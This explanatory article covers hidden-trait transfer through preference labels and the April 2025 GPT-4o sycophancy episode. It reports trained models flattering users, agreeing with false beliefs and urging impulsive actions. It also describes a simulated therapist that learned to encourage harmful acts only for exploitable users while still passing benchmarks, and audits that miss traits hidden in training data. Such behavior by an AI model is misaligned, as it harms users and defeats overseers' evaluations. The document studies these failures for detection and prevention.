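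Such results could pass an equivalence test. A developer who had set a margin of two points for harsh self-descriptions might reasonably treat the harsh and gentle judges as interchangeable on that outcome, at least after 80 steps. Training for much longer would require another test, because the experiment doesn't show where the effect would level off.

### A check before training

Kim and Choi divide transfer into four stages, and a developer can measure the first two without training anything.

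1. **Emission.** The trait has to affect the judge's scores. The tester has judges with opposite traits score the same responses, and checks that their scores differ more than those of judges with the same trait but differently worded instructions.
2. **Absorption.** The score differences have to favor responses that would move the student toward the trait.
3. **Transfer.** The effect has to build up over many training steps instead of canceling out.
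4. **Behavior.** The change in probabilities has to be large enough, and affect the right words, to change what the student writes.

Absorption needs the most explanation. For each response c, let d(c) be half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores. Let k(c) be the amount by which the response becomes more likely when the student moves slightly toward the trait. The first training step then changes the gap between the paired students roughly in proportion to:

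sum over responses of d(c) × k(c)

Absorption is the correlation between d and k. Suppose a harsh judge scores lists 1 and 2 higher than a gentle judge does, and scores lists 3 and 4 lower by the same amount. If a harsher student would write lists 1 and 2 more often and lists 3 and 4 less often, the sum is positive and the harsh judge makes its student harsher. If a harsher student would write lists 1 and 3 more often and lists 2 and 4 less often, by equal amounts, the terms cancel. As with the DPO loss, a difference between sources matters only if it correlates with a change the policy can make.

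Emission was present in nearly every cell, so it hardly helps predict where transfer will occur. Absorption is more useful, and correlated with transfer at 0.49 across 35 of the animal cells and at 0.65 in an experiment with 48 combinations of fine-tuned judge and animal pair. Among the cells with rude, harsh or persuasive judges, the three with the lowest absorption never showed transfer, and the other nine all started in the predicted direction.

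But correlations of that size leave more than half of the variation unexplained. The animal cell with the highest absorption, 0.42, had an S of only 0.007 over 16 pairs of runs. Two of the nine cells that started in the predicted direction later reversed, because the student's responses changed during training and the scores no longer favored the same direction. High absorption is therefore a good reason to run a full paired experiment, but low absorption doesn't rule out that a judge passes on a trait.

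The check also requires access to the student's weights and a list of traits to look for. Because the tester writes each trait into the judge's instructions, the result shows how easily the trait would pass to this student, not whether the judge already has it.

### Recovering an unknown trait

A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can try to work backward from the labels. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, developed a method called SALVE, which looks for a written instruction that would make a model behave as the training data would. It keeps the model's weights fixed and works in three steps:

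1. Replace the words of the model's instructions with adjustable numbers, and tune the numbers until the model fits the preference labels as well as possible.
2. Ask the model to put those tuned instructions into words.
3. Build up the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that fit the labels best.

Hu and colleagues tried this on sets of 25,000 real preference pairs. They had selected the pairs to pass on sycophancy or misalignment, though the pairs looked unrelated to either. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. An AI auditor then read each recovered instruction and made five guesses about how training on the data would change a model's behavior. The auditing score is the share of attempts in which at least one guess was right.

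For almost every model, at least one of the three runs received a high score, while randomly chosen pairs nearly always scored close to zero. One instruction recovered from the sycophancy data included the sentence "I will only compliment you", followed by a strange remark about carbohydrates. Single runs were much less reliable. Hu and colleagues published four of the sycophancy results, picked at random from each quarter of the range, which scored 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0. A tester should therefore run the method several times, and also on ordinary data for comparison.

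In a test on number sequences from models with animal preferences, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while a method in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed instructions never did. As the researchers mixed in more unrelated numbers, SALVE stopped naming the animal at about the point where the data stopped affecting a model trained on it. This is encouraging, because a detector that failed earlier would miss harmful datasets.

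However, all these datasets were built to carry a trait, and a single instruction may capture only a dataset's strongest effect. SALVE was less reliable when the researchers created the trait by changing a model's internal activations instead of its instructions. In about a third of those runs, it evaluated text that named the animal but selected something else that fitted the data better.

A tester can also look for the trait in the trained weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train copies of one model on different datasets written by the same teacher model. The skills each copy learns depend on its task, but a hidden trait should change every copy in a similar way. Their method finds the direction in which the weight changes are most consistent across copies, relative to how much they vary. The tester can then exaggerate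 that change in a model and check which topics appear in its output.

The method recovered animal preferences without the trait being specified in advance. Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure because it returns a direction even when there is no trait. They tested it on text written by a teacher model, not on preference labels. A developer could adapt it to labels by having one judge label several unrelated sets of pairs, but nobody has shown that this would work.

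A clean result from one audit may be weak evidence that the labels carry no hidden trait. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a model's activations on the training data showed no sign of the hidden animal preference, but its gradients showed some. Madl found that the right audit depends on which part of the network carries the trait. In Madl's experiments, a tendency toward sycophancy passed to the student at about 63 percent of the teacher's strength, and four different audits in two model families missed it. Madl concludes that no test that can be run before training has been validated for any naturally occurring case in the study, and that an audit used in the wrong situation gives false assurance.

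### From artificial tasks to real training data

Paired training can detect differences that all of these checks miss, but it requires many training runs. Kim and Choi calculate that the smallest average effect a test can detect with 80 percent power is about 2.8/√n standard deviations, where n is the number of pairs of runs. That is 0.99 for 8 pairs and 0.44 for 40. Forty pairs means 80 training runs, which is feasible with a model of 1 billion parameters but not with the largest models. Results from a small model may not apply to a larger one, because transfer depends on how closely the judge is related to the particular student.

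A result with one model or training method also may not apply to another. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Qwen was the most affected of three models, while Ministral hardly changed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues used different methods to train students on the same numbers from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 3 percent of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87 percent of the time when training could change only a very small set of added weights. With preference pairs, a stronger KL penalty in DPO increased transfer.

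A developer should therefore run paired tests with the same settings as the real training. The results also depend on the test questions. Many of the student models that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a short story.

The best evidence that something similar happens outside artificial tasks comes from OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers published their preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during DPO. About half of the preference pairs came from a rule that always ranked a response by Qwen3-32B above one by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.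 The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

Blank and colleagues then trained the model on these pairs alone, once with the original labels and once with every label reversed. The model gave up correct answers 35 percent of the time after training on the original labels and 0.6 percent of the time after training on the reversed ones. Across 15 training runs that used different pairs of models to write the responses, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy rate.

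Checks of the dataset's content found almost no sign of the sycophancy. Only 11 conversations involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them contained the behavior. An AI judge found that 5.9 percent of the preferred responses and 6.4 percent of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stated view, so the preferred responses were not visibly more agreeable. Removing the 60,000 pairs (of about 260,000) that a leading detection method ranked as most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy.

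Unlike in the experiments with number sequences, the two responses in each pair came from different models, so labels that consistently favored one model's writing were enough to produce the effect, and no judge needed a hidden trait. For the other half of OLMo 3's pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on those pairs alone raised sycophancy by less than half as much as the full dataset did, probably because the preferred responses came from a wider mix of models. A developer comparing two sources of labels can check for this problem before training by counting how often each source chooses each model's responses.

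## A deployed case: user feedback and GPT-4o in April 2025

Researchers found the sycophancy in OLMo 3 because they tested for it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without testing for sycophancy. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

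### What changed in training

OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory of a user's earlier conversations.

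A thumbs-up differs from a preference label because the user rates one response without comparing it with another. The user also wrote the prompt, has no labeling instructions and chooses whether to rate. A paid annotator usually has no personal stake in the question, but a user who asks whether to quit a job may want a particular answer.

OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By May 2, it more cautiously said that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought that user ratings had probably made the shift larger, because they sometimes favor agreeable responses.

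The posts leave some doubt about how new the use of these ratings in training was. In the earlier post, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, but in the later one it described that data as an addition.

### What the checks showed

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before a release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
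| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No separate result published |

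None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well.

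The A/B test was not independent evidence, because user ratings were both a training signal and one of its outcomes.

A larger A/B test would not have solved this. Suppose users state a mistaken belief in 5 percent of conversations, and an update makes the model agree with them in 40 percent of those conversations instead of 20 percent. If agreeing makes a thumbs-up ten percentage points more likely, the overall approval rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. With more users, the developer could measure that rise more precisely, but it would still look like a small improvement.

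### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on expert impressions or indirect measurements even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

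OpenAI planned to revise how it collected and used feedback for training, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say in either post whether it had removed the thumbs signal.

OpenAI's later measurements suggest that sycophancy fell. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article in the Hungarian technology publication PCW Plus, reports that OpenAI found sycophantic answers in 14.5 percent of targeted tests with GPT-4o and less than 6 percent with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, the rate fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from handling user ratings differently.

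### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The episode shows that an update with a new source of labels can pass a developer's usual checks while an unmeasured behavior gets much worse. OpenAI changed several things together and published no controlled comparison, so we can't conclude that the new source caused the change. OpenAI also added user ratings to its existing signals instead of replacing one with the other, so we can't learn from this episode how a model trained only on user ratings would differ from one trained only on paid annotators' labels.

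Even with a perfect record of the combined update, we might not be able to attribute a definite share of the blame to user ratings. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model is equally likely to correct the user or agree before training. The main reward signal scores the correction 0.4 points higher, user ratings would score agreement 0.3 points higher, and another change halves the main signal's 0.4-point gap. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correction by e^(score difference / 0.1).

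| Training | Score advantage of the correction | Share of responses that correct the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main signal only | 0.4 | 98% |
| User ratings added | 0.1 | 73% |
| Main signal weakened | 0.2 | 88% |
| Both changes | −0.1 | 27% |

User ratings alone reduce corrections by 25 points and the other change alone reduces them by 10, but together they reduce them by 71, which is 36 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

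OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so it may have had models that could help separate the causes. It would have helped to run a sycophancy evaluation on a version with only the thumbs signal and on versions with each of the other changes alone. OpenAI reported no such results in either post. A full comparison would also need replicate runs and a version with all the changes except the thumbs signal.

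ChatGPT's memory may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* later tested 14 models on messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every model, by an average of 7.0 points and a range of 0.3 (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o mini). This makes it harder to attribute the April change to ratings alone, although a written profile may not work like ChatGPT's memory.

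### Whether users reward agreement

OpenAI's explanation holds only if users sometimes rate agreeable responses more highly. Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude are consistent with this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated interactions, using an AI classifier to identify conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgments or let the chatbot make personal decisions for them. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

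Users who appeared to have actually adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgments in ways that conflicted with their own values, and in many of these conversations users expressed regret. Harm may therefore lower ratings only when users notice it during the conversation. The study is observational, so Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a less agreeable response.

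People may favor agreement most when they judge answers to their own questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that labels from the person who wrote the prompt produce a more sycophantic model than labels from someone else. Someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to mention it in a prompt and then prefer the answer that agrees with it. An independent labeler is less likely to hold the same belief.

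Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture, and existing preference data only partly support it. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that when these users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more validating answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers played the part of users, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Over all kinds of claims, however, the margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF (10.6 points) than in Chatbot Arena (8.6). The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the differences in margin may not come from the labelers.

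### Whether training on user ratings produces sycophancy

For an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty, Shapira and colleagues derive exactly how much a reward model changes the rate of agreement. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For one prompt, with averages and covariance taken over the starting model's responses:

change in the agreement rate = covariance of A and e^(r/β) / average of e^(r/β)

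The agreement rate rises under a strong penalty (large β) if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. With a weak penalty, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can raise it even if corrections score higher on average.

The researchers tested how often the average score favors agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. Public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each question. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the chosen response more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. The decrease fits OpenAI's suggestion that a reward signal can hold sycophancy in check, but it occurred only on some prompts.

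The closest controlled test of real user ratings comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1 percent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety in the training reward the same but varying the weight on the predicted reaction. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

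| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A developer who looked only at user reactions would have chosen the version with the lowest helpfulness score. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model therefore learned partly from when people react, as well as from what they like, and the version with the highest weight sometimes repeated its goodbyes while the user was still typing.

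Responses also became more cheerful, while their length hardly changed. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and they trained only one model at each weight, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. But the experiment isolates the effect of adding a user signal, which the GPT-4o episode did not.

Making a model's tone warmer can also make it more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11.0 points on questions in which the user stated a belief. Together with Meta's result, this suggests that user ratings can lead to a warmer tone, which can lead to more agreement with users' mistakes. No experiment here tested both steps in the same model, and Meta's cheerful tone may differ from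 the warmth in the other study.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported much more extreme behavior five months before the GPT-4o update, in models trained on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. After repeated training on these ratings, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior. When only 2 percent of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and treated nearly everyone else appropriately. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would give such ratings.

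These studies make OpenAI's account plausible. Real users sometimes reward agreement, and adding their reactions to training can change a model's tone and make it less helpful. But none of the studies trained a model on real users' ratings and then compared its sycophancy with a control's, so the size of the effect in GPT-4o remains unknown.

Replacing user ratings with an AI judge's scores would not necessarily prevent sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* trained a small Llama model with AI judges instructed to emphasize either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. The researchers first picked 20 values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the models inappropriately agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time when the judge emphasized the value and 36.9 percent when it emphasized the opposite. For supportiveness, the gap was 6.0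 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasizing the value increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

The sycophancy evaluations that OpenAI added might also miss a change that affects few users. In the experiment where 2 percent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard sycophancy benchmarks. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, benchmark scores improved but the harmful behavior remained. A developer who trains on user ratings therefore needs to test the model on conversations like those that produced the ratings and report results separately for the users most likely to reward agreement.
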